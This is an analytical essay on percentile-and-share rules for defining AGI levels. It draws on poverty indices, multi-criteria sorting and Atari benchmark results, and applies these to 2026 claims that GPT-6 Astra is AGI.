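*A Definition of AGI* uses the individual because it aims to measure human-level AI rather than predict automation. Other papers use the composite and acknowledge that it describes something superhuman. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full" AGI as doing essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above top-expert level, and notes that no human has this kind of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues say that a system that matched but did not exceed human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. The nearest equivalent in the Levels paper, Expert AGI, is two levels below superintelligence.

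## Sorting into levels, as in poverty measurement and decision analysis

Economists have to decide whether someone who earns enough but never went to school is poor. Bank analysts have to assign risk classes to loan applicants who look good on some criteria and bad on others. Both groups combine uneven results into one label, and both have developed versions of the percentile-and-share rule, with one threshold for each result and another for how many results must meet it. Their work shows what such rules overlook and how to keep a series of levels consistent.

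### Two cutoffs for poverty

Alkire and Foster (2011), in *Counting and multidimensional poverty measurement*, use a cutoff within each dimension of life, such as income or schooling, to decide whether a person is deprived in it. They then use a second cutoff, *k*, and count a person as poor if the dimensions in which they are deprived carry at least a share *k* of the total weight.

In *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*, Alkire, Foster and colleagues give an example with four people and four equally weighted dimensions. The cutoffs are an income of 500, five years of schooling, not being malnourished, and having improved sanitation.

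| Person | Income | Years of schooling | Malnourished | Improved sanitation | Share of dimensions deprived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 14 | no | yes | 0 |
| 2 | 300 | 13 | no | no | 50% |
| 3 | 400 | 3 | yes | no | 100% |
| 4 | 800 | 1 | no | yes | 25% |

With *k* at 50 per cent, persons 2 and 3 are poor. Under the union rule, any deprivation is enough, so persons 2, 3 and 4 are poor. Under the intersection rule, a person must be deprived in everything, so only person 3 is poor.

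In AGI definitions, the system takes the place of the person, the tasks are the dimensions, and the percentile *p* is the cutoff within each. Poverty measures count failures and AGI definitions count passes, so being poor corresponds to not reaching the level. The union rule, under which one deprivation makes a person poor, matches the minimum rule, under which one failed task blocks the level. The intersection rule, under which a person is poor only if deprived in every dimension, matches a rule that grants the level for a single pass.

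The United Nations uses this method in its global Multidimensional Poverty Index, with *k* at one third. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) gives a weight of 1/6 to each of four health and education indicators, such as nutrition and school attendance, and 1/18 to each of six living standards indicators, such as electricity and drinking water. A person is therefore poor if deprived in any two of the health and education indicators, in one of them and three of the living standards, or in all six living standards. A person has to clear the cutoffs on more than two thirds of the total weight to avoid counting as poor. In a definition of AGI, that threshold would be a fairly lenient reading of "most".

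### What the headcount misses

By this measure, 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in the 108 countries covered are poor, or 18.9 per cent. Economists call this percentage the headcount ratio, *H*. In the example with four people, *H* is 50 per cent.

Suppose person 2 had had only three years of schooling instead of 13. Person 2 would then be deprived in three of the four dimensions, but the headcount *H* would still be 50 per cent, because this person was already poor.

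Alkire and Foster's remedy is to multiply the headcount by the average share of dimensions in which poor people are deprived, called the intensity, *A*:

*M*₀ = *H* × *A*.

Persons 2 and 3 are deprived in 50 and 100 per cent of the dimensions, so *A* is 75 per cent and *M*₀ is 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.375. If person 2 also lacks schooling, *A* rises to 87.5 per cent and *M*₀ to 0.4375. *M*₀ is also the share of all possible deprivations that the poor suffer. With four people and four dimensions, that share is 6 of 16 at first and 7 of 16 after the change.

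Two of the six deprivations are in income, two in sanitation, and one each in schooling and nutrition, so income and sanitation each account for a third of *M*₀. The headcount can't be broken down by dimension.

Quite different societies can also have the same *M*₀. Alkire and colleagues compare the society above with one in which three out of four people are poor and each poor person is deprived in half the dimensions. There *H* is 75 per cent and *A* is 50 per cent, so *M*₀ is again 0.375. They recommend publishing *H* and *A* alongside *M*₀.

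The adjustment also doesn't fully remove the incentive to help whoever is closest to the cutoff. Suppose a government can remove one deprivation. If it gives person 3 sanitation, the poor still have five of 16 possible deprivations. If it gives person 2 sanitation instead, person 2 is no longer poor, so their low income isn't counted either, and only four are left. *M*₀ falls twice as far when the government helps person 2, although person 3 is much worse off.

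### The same adjustment for AI systems

Occupations can take the place of people in a headcount under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which requires a system to reach the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every non-physical occupation. *H* is then the share of occupations in which the system falls short, and *A* is the average share of tasks it fails in those occupations. The table applies these measures to systems X and Y from the earlier example with three occupations, and to an invented predecessor of X.

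| | Lawyers | Accountants | Translators | *H* | *A* | *M*₀ | All tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's predecessor | 99% | 98% | 40% | 33% | 60% | 20% | 21% |
| X | 99% | 98% | 88% | 33% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Y | 90% | 91% | 90% | 0 | – | 0 | 9.7% |

Between X's predecessor and X, the share of translators' tasks passed more than doubles, but the number of occupations passed does not change, since one in three is still short of the threshold. *M*₀ falls from 20 to 4 per cent, so it tracks a developer's progress towards this definition better than the list of occupations already passed.

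Y has the best possible *M*₀ even though it fails nearly twice as many tasks as X. *M*₀ ignores failures in any occupation that meets the 90 per cent threshold, just as the poverty measure ignores the deprivations of people who aren't poor. That makes sense when the aim is to describe the poor, but an employer of lawyers would want to know that Y fails one legal task in ten, so the last column belongs in the report as well.

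When there is only one list of tasks, the population is a single system, and the adjustment amounts to publishing the share of tasks it fails next to the verdict. Profile A, the invented system with results from the 99th percentile down to the 5th, fails 20 per cent of its tasks, so it isn't Competent when the required share is 90 per cent. A system that failed 70 per cent would get the same verdict.

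Another version of Alkire and Foster's method also measures how far each result falls below the cutoff. The gap is the distance to the cutoff divided by the cutoff, so an income of 300 against a cutoff of 500 has a gap of 0.4. Profile A's two failures at the Competent level, at the 20th and 5th percentiles, have gaps of 0.6 and 0.9. Alkire and colleagues restrict this version to scales with a true zero, such as income. Percentiles seem to qualify, but the same results in standard deviations don't, because the Competent cutoff, the human median, is then 0 and the formula divides by the cutoff. Listing the failed percentiles is probably safer than averaging the gaps.

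None of these additions helps decide who is poor, or which systems qualify. In a memo to Coneval, the Mexican agency that evaluates social policy, Alkire and Foster (2009) wrote that there was broad agreement on *M*₀ but perhaps less on how to identify the poor. Permanyer and Riffe (2015), in *Multidimensional poverty measurement*, criticise the two cutoffs as insensitive to many subtle considerations that should affect who counts as poor. For example, the UN's index treats a household with an undernourished member and a child out of school the same as one deprived in all six living-standards indicators, because both score exactly one third. A percentile-and-share rule likewise treats all failures of equal weight as interchangeable.

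### Sorting by weighted majority

Decision analysts distinguish between ranking options and sorting them. Ranking loan applicants identifies the best one, but even the best may be a bad risk, so a bank also needs to sort applicants by comparing each with fixed standards. AGI levels are standards of this kind, since the best system in the world can still be below Competent.

ELECTRE TRI is one of the most widely studied sorting methods. Each category has a lower boundary on every criterion, each criterion has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. An option meets a category's boundary if both of these conditions hold:

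- the criteria on which it is at least as good as the boundary have a total weight of at least λ, a number between one half and 1
- there is no veto, meaning no criterion on which it is far worse than the boundary

An option goes into the highest category whose boundary it meets. The version without vetoes, called majority-rule sorting (MR-Sort), is the same as the percentile-and-share rule except for its terminology.

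| Majority-rule sorting | Levels of AGI |
|---|---|
| criteria | cognitive tasks, not listed |
| boundaries | 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults |
| weights | not specified |
| majority threshold λ | "most" tasks |
| vetoes | left as an open question |

A bank that gave its analysts only the boundaries would get different classifications from different analysts, as happens with AGI.

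ELECTRE TRI has an "optimistic" version, which admits an option unless the boundary clearly beats it. Suppose there are five equally weighted tasks, λ is 80 per cent, and a system is above the human median on two tasks and below it on three. Under the usual "pessimistic" version, the system fails because it is ahead on only 40 per cent of the tasks. Under the optimistic version, it is admitted because the median person is ahead on only 60 per cent, which is also less than 80. The two versions differ in where they place the burden of proof. People who call a system AGI until someone shows that humans are clearly ahead are using the optimistic version, which can admit a system that is behind on most tasks.

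Bouyssou and Marchant (2005), in *An axiomatic approach to noncompensatory sorting methods in MCDM, I* (MCDM is multiple-criteria decision making), work out which sets of verdicts a pessimistic rule can produce. They call these rules noncompensatory, although a pass on one criterion can still make up for a failure on another.

They find that two conditions are enough to identify such a rule when there are no vetoes. First, the order of results on each criterion must be consistent, so that a result that is better in one comparison is never worse in another. Second, the verdicts must distinguish only two grades on each criterion, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Vetoes allow a third grade, and an option that gets it on any criterion must be rejected.

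These conditions let us test what rule people are following, even if they haven't stated one. Suppose someone makes these judgments about five systems, each with a percentile in mathematics and one in writing.

| Mathematics | Writing | AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | yes |
| 99 | 40 | yes |
| 40 | 99 | yes |
| 60 | 40 | no |
| 40 | 60 | no |

The verdict changes between 60 and 99 in mathematics when writing is at 40, and between 40 and 60 when writing is at 60, so this person distinguishes at least three grades in mathematics. A veto doesn't explain the lowest grade, because this person accepts the system with 40 in mathematics and 99 in writing. No combination of weights, cutoffs and vetoes fits these answers, but an average of at least 60 fits all five. Someone who gives such answers is using a mean rule, even if they talk about "most tasks".

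### Levels that contradict each other

An Expert system is also Competent if every level uses the same tasks, weights, comparison group and required share. Every result at or above the 90th percentile is also at or above the 50th, so S(50) is never smaller than S(90), and a system that meets the required share at the 90th percentile also meets it at the 50th.

This can fail if the required share changes from level to level, for example if Competent requires 90 per cent of tasks and Expert requires 60 per cent.

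| Level | Percentile | Share required | Profile A's share | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 50 | 90% | 80% | no |
| Expert | 90 | 60% | 60% | yes |

Profile A meets the threshold for Expert but not the one for Competent. ELECTRE TRI starts with the highest category and stops at the first one whose boundary the option meets, so it would classify A as Expert. Starting with the lowest category and stopping at the first failure would place A below Competent.

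*An axiomatic approach to noncompensatory sorting methods in MCDM, II* (Bouyssou and Marchant, 2005) covers sorting into several ordered categories and includes a version of ELECTRE TRI in which each category has its own majority threshold. A higher category's threshold can't be below a lower category's. More generally, any set of criteria that is enough for a higher category must be enough for every lower one. Using different weights for different levels can also violate this condition. If the Expert level counted only professional tasks and the Competent level counted everyday tasks as well, a system that was excellent at law but very bad at planning a trip could be Expert without being Competent.

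There are still sensible reasons to want the required share of tasks to fall at higher levels. One might think that a Competent system shouldn't have many serious gaps, while an Expert system needs to excel only at a majority of tasks. To combine the two, the requirements must be cumulative, so that Expert means at least the 90th percentile on 60 per cent of tasks and at least the 50th on 90 per cent. This rule is consistent, but it allows a system to skip a level. Profile A fails both levels, but if its result at the 20th percentile rose to the 50th, it would meet both requirements at once and go from below Competent straight to Expert.

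Levels can also keep the percentile fixed and raise only the share of tasks. In one of Bouyssou and Marchant's examples, three categories have the same boundary but different majority thresholds of 55, 60 and 70 per cent. An AGI scale like this might require median human performance on 60, 80 and then 100 per cent of tasks, which would put profile A on the second level. Such a scale would measure a system's breadth, whereas the Levels paper raises only the percentile.

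### Must-pass tasks

Morris and colleagues leave open whether metacognitive tasks should be must-pass, so that failing one would block a level, but they explain why such tasks matter. Nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use, so a general system has to be able to learn new skills. For people to work with it safely, it also has to ask for help when it needs it, which requires some ability to assess its own limits.

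One way to make a task must-pass is to give it a large weight. Alkire and colleagues note that if a single dimension has a weight of *k* or more, anyone deprived in it is poor. For AGI levels, the equivalent is a weight of more than 1 − *s*, because a system that fails the task can't reach the required share *s* on the other tasks alone. That is more than 10 per cent of the total weight when the required share is 90 per cent, and more than 40 per cent when it is 60 per cent.

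Bouyssou and Marchant give an example with three criteria weighted 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and a λ of two thirds. If the criteria are learning, writing and arithmetic, a system needs learning plus one of the others, because writing and arithmetic together come to only 0.5. The drawback is that a pass in learning also provides three quarters of the weight needed for the level. Someone who thinks a system can't be general without learning may not think that learning makes it nearly general.

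A veto avoids this problem because it blocks systems that fail badly without giving extra credit to those that pass. It also distinguishes near misses from very low scores: a system at the 45th percentile in learning would fail one task at the Competent level, while a system at the 5th would be barred from the level.

Vetoes must also be consistent across levels, so a result that blocks one level must block every higher one, though higher levels may add vetoes. Suppose a result below the 10th percentile in learning new skills or in knowing when to ask for help blocks Competent and every higher level, and a result below the 25th blocks Expert and every higher level. Profile A's level at a 60 per cent share then depends on which abilities its two worst results measure.

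| Task at the 5th percentile | Task at the 20th percentile | Profile A's level |
|---|---|---|
| recalling dates | writing songs | Expert |
| recalling dates | knowing when to ask for help | Competent |
| learning new skills | writing songs | below Competent |

Morris and colleagues themselves apply something like a veto when they rate the image generator DALL-E 2. They put it at the Expert level but not at Exceptional because it sometimes draws hands with the wrong number of fingers or produces illegible text. These failures block the higher level but not the lower one, which the consistency condition allows. But Morris and colleagues don't say how bad or how frequent a failure must be to block a level.

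A veto on single criteria can't express every reasonable requirement. Bouyssou and Marchant point out that in their model, two results that are each tolerable can't be unacceptable together. But people could manage an AI system that learns slowly but asks for help, and perhaps one that learns quickly but rarely asks, while a system that learns slowly and rarely asks could be unusable. Instead of a veto, a rule could require a pass on at least one of the two tasks. The general form of their model allows this because users can specify which sets of criteria are sufficient without deriving them from weights.

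The case against must-pass tasks is that each one moves the rule closer to requiring success at everything and makes the level depend on an individual test, which can be wrong. If each test wrongly fails a good system one time in ten, a system that deserved to pass five independent must-pass tests would fail at least one of them about 41 per cent of the time.

Another option is to attach the requirement to a particular use of the system. Morris and colleagues have a separate scale for autonomy, which runs from people doing everything to an AI agent acting on its own. They suggest that the more autonomous roles may work well only if a system has strong metacognitive abilities, such as knowing when to consult a person. A system could then be rated Competent for its share of tasks and still be unsuitable for unsupervised work. A veto for systems that fail to ask for help seems to fit better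 here, since that failure does the most harm when nobody is checking the work.

Bouyssou and Marchant mention a model with the opposite of a veto, in which one sufficiently impressive result admits an option whatever its other results. Anyone who would call a system AGI because it solved one famous problem is applying such a rule. This is the same as setting the required share to a single task, except that it must be a particular one.

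### Levels or curves

Sorting always produces jumps, and with uneven systems they can be large. Suppose a system is at the 99th percentile on six of ten equally weighted tasks and at zero on the other four. If "most tasks" means at least 60 per cent, the system is Exceptional. If one of the six results then falls to zero, only half the tasks meet any of the thresholds, and the system drops from Exceptional to below Competent. Its share curve, which gives the share of tasks at or above each percentile, falls by 10 points.

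Publishing the curve would avoid these jumps and show which comparisons between systems depend on the thresholds. If one system's curve is never below another's, the first system passes every percentile-and-share rule that the second passes. Economists use a similar idea, called dominance, when one population looks poorer than another at every reasonable cutoff.

If the curves cross, the ranking changes at the crossing point. Profile B, the invented system at the 60th percentile on every task, has a share of 100 per cent up to the 60th percentile and zero above it. Profile A's curve is lower than B's between the 5th and 60th percentiles and higher from there to the 99th. So B does at least as well as A under any rule with *p* at 60 or below, and A does at least as well as B under any rule with *p* above 60. People who disagree about which system is more general can see from the curves that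 they disagree about *p*.

A curve doesn't show which tasks the system fails. Profile A has the same curve whether its 5th-percentile result is in recalling dates or in learning new skills, so the results on any must-pass tasks have to be published with the tasks named. The curve also doesn't show the weights, so readers who would weight the tasks differently need the full percentile profile.

Laws and contracts often need a yes or no, which a curve doesn't give. As a compromise, an AI developer could announce a level together with *p*, *s*, the weights, and the results for each group of tasks. UNDP does something similar with the UN's poverty index, publishing the headline percentage along with the indicators, their weights, and separate estimates for 1,360 regions within countries. If a contract depends on the level, the parties need to agree on *p*, *s*, and the weights before anyone tests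 the system.

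## Atari games, one table of scores under four rules

Comparing the rules on real systems requires many systems, an agreed list of tasks and a human score for each task. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a reward, have had all three for about a decade. Their tasks are 57 video games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, and the reward is the game score.

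Atari games entered AI research with *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), software that lets programs play them. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) repeats the original case for using them to test general competence. The games are varied, each is interesting enough to represent situations that might arise in practice, and their designers weren't AI researchers, so nobody built them to suit a particular AI method.

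### One tester's scores

A good score is about 15 in Pong and about 7,000 in Alien, so researchers convert every result to a common scale:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random),

where "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random. Random play gets 0 per cent and the human reference gets 100. In Beam Rider, random play scores 364, the human 16,927 and the agent MuZero 454,994, according to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). MuZero's normalised score is therefore 454,630 / 16,563, or 2,745 per cent.

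The human reference scores go back to a 2015 Nature paper by Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind that presented the DQN agent. A professional games tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 rounds of at most five minutes each. Researchers still use a tester's scores as fixed references, for example in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* notes, however, that the reference values vary across the literature.

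With a single human tester, an agent's percentile can only be 0 or 100. A normalised score measures how far the agent's score is from that person's, not how the agent would rank among people. *The Arcade Learning Environment* had already warned about human reference scores, because people often play without trying to maximise their score and bring knowledge that an agent lacks.

### Six agents, two winners

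Badia and colleagues, also at DeepMind, compared six agents on all 57 games. MuZero learns a model of each game and uses it to plan ahead. R2D2 has a memory of recent play and learns from many copies playing at once. The table also includes two variants of R2D2. NGU, short for "Never Give Up", gets extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agent57 is an improved NGU that adjusts for each game how much it explores and how much it values distant rewards.

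| Agent | Mean | Median | 5th percentile of its games | Games above the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 5,662% | 2,382% | 0.03% | 51 |
| R2D2 (bandit) | 5,462% | 2,358% | 93% | 54 |
| Agent57 | 4,766% | 1,933% | 117% | 57 |
| R2D2 | 4,622% | 1,936% | 50% | 52 |
| R2D2 (Retrace) | 3,518% | 1,458% | 48% | 52 |
| NGU | 3,422% | 1,360% | 64% | 51 |

The percentile here is over games, not people, so an agent scores below the figure shown on about 5 per cent of its games. MuZero has the best mean and median, while Agent57 has the best 5th percentile and beats the tester on the most games. R2D2 (bandit) is second in every column, which arguably makes it the safest choice for someone who doesn't know which rule to use.

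All six agents outperform the tester on "most" games. A 90 per cent rule requires 52 games, since 0.9 × 57 is 51.3. MuZero and NGU miss that by one game, and two of the R2D2 agents pass with exactly 52. A 95 per cent rule requires 55 games, and only Agent57 qualifies. It is also the only agent that passes the minimum rule.

Ranking agents by the score they reach on a given share of the games, instead of by whether they beat the tester, also changes the order.

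| Share of games | Agent57 | R2D2 (bandit) | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 117% | 93% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 184% | 117% | 76% |
| 80% | 325% | 304% | 171% |
| 70% | 615% | 648% | 503% |
| 60% | 1,091% | 1,299% | 1,173% |
| 50% | 1,933% | 2,358% | 2,382% |

Agent57 leads when the required share of games is 80 per cent or more, R2D2 (bandit) leads at 60 and 70 per cent, and MuZero leads only at 50 per cent.

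### Why the weakest games got the attention

Badia and colleagues argue that earlier agents had achieved good averages by doing extremely well on many games while failing badly at several of the hardest. To measure this, they also cap each game's score at 100 per cent before averaging, so that a high score in one game can't make up for a failure in another. Agent57 gets 100 on this capped mean, NGU 95.1 and MuZero 89.9, the lowest of the six agents.

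MuZero and NGU each beat the tester on 51 games. The capped figures imply that NGU averaged about 53 per cent of the tester's level on its other six games, and MuZero about 4 per cent.

The failures also had identifiable causes. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, an agent may need hundreds of actions before it gets any reward, so it has to explore without feedback. In Skiing, the reward comes only at the end of the run, and the agent has to work out which gate it missed much earlier. Badia and colleagues considered these problems that any general learning method should solve, but an average over 57 games would hide failures on them.

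A mean rule gives developers little reason to work on Skiing. The tester scored −4,337, random play scores −17,098 and the best possible score is −3,272, so a perfect run has a normalised score of only 108 per cent. Gaining 20,000 points in Beam Rider, less than a twentieth of MuZero's score there, would raise an agent's mean by more than going from random play to a perfect run in Skiing.

Agent57 passed the tester on 51 games within its first 5 billion frames of play, but needed 78 billion for Skiing, which is about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presents a successor, MEME, that passed the tester on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play.

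Agent57's record of beating the human benchmark in all 57 games may be slightly inflated, because Badia and colleagues recorded its highest average score during training, not its final score. Its best score in Skiing was 108 per cent, so a small drop could put it below the benchmark in that game. They also acknowledge that MuZero's results show how much Agent57's average could improve.

### World records instead of a tester

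Before Agent57 appeared, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) objected in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that the tester was far from the best human player. They replaced the tester's scores with world records, which were available for 58 of the 61 games they evaluated. On the usual scale, the median world record is about 4,400 per cent, while the median for Rainbow, a leading agent of the time, is about 200 per cent.

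On a scale where the record is 100 per cent, Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.2 per cent and beat the record in two games. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained it under stricter conditions, including some randomness in the controls, the median was 2.6 per cent and it beat one record. Their improved agent, Rainbow-IQN, had a median of 3.1 per cent and beat four records when games had no time limit. In most games, the agents scored below 10 per cent.

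The time limit matters because some agents never die in easy games such as Atlantis, so their score grows with the time allowed. Such an agent gets about six times as many points in 30 minutes as in five. Record holders often played for hours, whereas the 2015 tester had five minutes per round.

World records are a very demanding baseline. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which presents the agent Dreamer, reports that the tester's scores average only 13 per cent of the record. A professional would therefore fail as badly as many of the agents, and probably no individual could match all 58 records. Toromanoff and colleagues' standard is right for "superhuman" but too high for "human-level".

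Measuring scores against the record doesn't remove the problem with averages either. After 200 million frames, MuZero's mean was 66 per cent of the record and Dreamer's was 74. With each game capped at 100 per cent, those means fall to 34 and 38, so nearly half of each average came from points above the record.

In the *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025) from his company, Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack took a more favourable view of recent agents, writing that those given hundreds of millions of frames are now around or above the top reported human scores in most games. That looks generous for MEME, at least in the first twelve games of the alphabetical list. After a billion frames, MEME beat the record given in the Dreamer paper in two of those games (Assault and Bank Heist), came within about 15 per cent of it in three, and scored below 6 per cent of it in another three.

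### Medians, middle halves and whole curves

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined how the field summarised such results. A mean can depend on a few outlying games. The median of 57 games is the 29th score, so it stays the same even if an agent scores zero on the 28 games below it.

They recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. They also recommend the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall from a target such as the tester's score and is closely related to Badia and colleagues' capped mean.

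*Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lim, Sha and colleagues, 2025) averages the results of four agents on Atari 100k, which allows about two hours of play on each of 26 games. The averages range from 635 per cent in Boxing to 1.4 per cent in Seaquest. The summaries below, calculated from these averages, show how much such summaries can differ.

| Summary of the same 26 scores | Result |
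|---|---|
| Mean | 110% |
| Median | 67% |
| Interquartile mean | 65% |
| Mean with each game capped at 100% | 57% |
| Games above the tester | 10 of 26 |
| Worst game | 1.4% |

The average agent is above human level only by the mean. Boxing and Krull account for 41 per cent of the total, and the mean of the other 24 games is 70 per cent.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend publishing score distributions, which give the fraction of runs above each score. A score distribution is the share curve with normalised scores in place of percentiles and runs in place of tasks. They found that on large benchmarks one agent's curve is rarely higher than another's at every score. For example, the agent IQN seems better than Rainbow from twice the tester's score upwards and worse below that.

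### How many runs

Training the same agent twice on the same game can give very different scores, because both the game and the learning involve chance. Researchers typically trained an agent three to ten times per game and published one summary figure. Agarwal and colleagues trained five agents 100 times each on Atari 100k, then drew small samples of those runs to see what a researcher with fewer runs would have reported.

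The medians in published papers were often far too high or too low, and the agent DER was probably better than OTR, which had seemed to beat it. Even with 100 runs, two identical experiments could produce medians that differed by 20 per cent. Detecting a real improvement of 25 per cent took about 25 runs with the median. The interquartile mean needed considerably fewer, which is the main argument for it.

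A rule that counts games has the same difficulty near its threshold. MuZero, with 51 games, misses a 90 per cent requirement that R2D2 meets with 52, and Badia and colleagues averaged only three runs per game for R2D2.

### The argument since 2025

Papers now commonly report several summary statistics together. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) gives the median, interquartile mean, mean and optimality gap for ten games, all with margins of error. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses the interquartile mean because easy games such as Breakout, Boxing and Krull inflate the ordinary mean. It also gives a score distribution.

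Lim and colleagues think these measures still hide failures. The leading agent in their comparison had a mean score of 146 per cent, but it averaged 21 times as much on the 13 games that suit AI as on the 13 that suit people. That implies averages of roughly 279 and 13 per cent. They object that the interquartile mean discards whole games, not just outliers, and that a plotted score distribution draws attention to the highest scores.

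Lim and colleagues instead propose the harmonic mean of the two halves' averages, which would be about 25 per cent for that agent. It penalises imbalance between the halves, but high scores on some games can still make up for low scores on others within each half. They chose the halves by looking at how earlier agents had performed, and their own new agent ranks first on the measure. Neither fact makes it a bad measure, but a fixed split would need updating as agents changed.

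*SUN* (2026), about an agent that seeks out novelty, shows how a summary score can drop results from the hardest tasks. One version of the agent ranks second by interquartile mean but fifth by median, because it collapses in some runs of the two hardest mazes and the interquartile mean discards those runs. *SUN* treats this as a reason to prefer the interquartile mean, since it describes typical performance. But a definition of AGI is meant to detect failures on hard tasks, among other things, which is a reason not to use the interquartile mean there.

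Some researchers shorten the list of games instead. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) reports an estimate of the 57-game median from only three games: Battle Zone, Name This Game and Phoenix. This saves a lot of computing, but an estimate of the median can't show whether an agent has learned a particular game, such as Skiing. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) finds that which algorithm appears best depends on the metric, the data and how much effort researchers spend tuning each algorithm.

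### What carries over to language models

Results under definitions of AGI levels depend on the rule in the same way, because this follows from arithmetic. Researchers agreed on the Atari games and the formula, but the mean and the count still gave different winners.

Other features of the Atari results don't transfer so easily. The list of games was fixed, small and designed by outsiders, whereas people who apply AGI definitions to language models first have to settle on a list of tasks. Normalised scores, unlike percentiles, also have no general ceiling, so one game can add thousands of points to a mean.

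The Atari baseline was a single tester, whereas the best baselines for language models include hundreds of people. But when record holders replaced the tester, "superhuman" agents rated poorly on the same games, much as GPT-4's bar exam percentile fell against stronger candidates.

Claims about Atari usually concerned a learning method, so researchers had to repeat the training several times. But a claim that a particular language model is AGI concerns one trained system, so the relevant repetition is to give that system the same task several times.

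Badia and colleagues also trained Agent57 separately for each of the 57 games, though with the same method and settings throughout. Keen Technologies notes that an agent that learns one game and then moves on to others plays almost at random when it returns to the first. Agent57's perfect count therefore comes from 57 separately trained agents, whereas a language model that passed 57 tasks would do so as one system.

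## The 2026 claims that AGI has arrived, rule by rule

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he answered that AGI no longer triggers anything in a contract, as it once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and that he now regards it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026).

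Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) points out that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and that Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's Texas campus. Huang had already said in March 2026 that AGI had arrived, according to Huxiu's *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026), a Chinese article on what would count as AGI. The article also reports that in 2024 he suggested AGI might be five years away if it meant passing almost every test designed for people. That definition requires a system to pass close to 100 per cent of the tests, and does not compare it with any group of people.

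In September neither executive gave a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society notes in its review of their statements. No test result could therefore show that either was wrong. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

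### The rules behind the reactions

Several of the experts who responded applied a standard, though they rarely spelled it out. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His standard is a minimum rule over everyday tasks. Under a 90 per cent rule, a few such failures wouldn't matter.

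Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to the definitions themselves. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, so the phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter weights tasks by factors that have little to do with intelligence. The company has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. She doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it against, but that is also a reason not to conclude that it isn't AGI.

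Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* includes three more views. Blaise Agüera y Arcas still holds that language models have been general since they first mastered language, however poor their answers, which amounts to requiring breadth and setting *p* close to zero. The AI researcher Joscha Bach wants a system that learns better than today's models from far less text, which no percentile of finished work can measure. Ben Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself. Whether that speed improves Astra's percentile depends on whether the comparison group works to a time limit.

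*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, applies criteria the firm published in August 2025, which require software to pursue goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It rates Astra as "competent", but the Levels paper uses that word differently. Forrester's competent stage requires a system to be effective within a specific domain under close supervision, which the Levels paper would classify as narrow. Gary Marcus, who complained that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions, prefers a list of ten tasks. Forrester replies that several of them would require something closer to superintelligence.

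### One model or several

The AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing, including the Levels paper and the ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage drew up. It starts from the position that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. It lists evidence from earlier GPT models, not Astra, for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a program must create something its designers can't explain. Astra had not been directly evaluated on other proposed dimensions.

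The AGI Society's review also warns against crediting one system with what several have shown. OpenAI announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem within days of the claims, but a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. Combining systems can make a large difference under any rule that counts tasks. If one system passes tasks 1 to 6 out of ten and another passes tasks 5 to 10, each scores 60 per cent, but a combined list of what AI can do would give 100 per cent. The same problem arose with Agent57, whose perfect record on 57 Atari games came from 57 separately trained agents.

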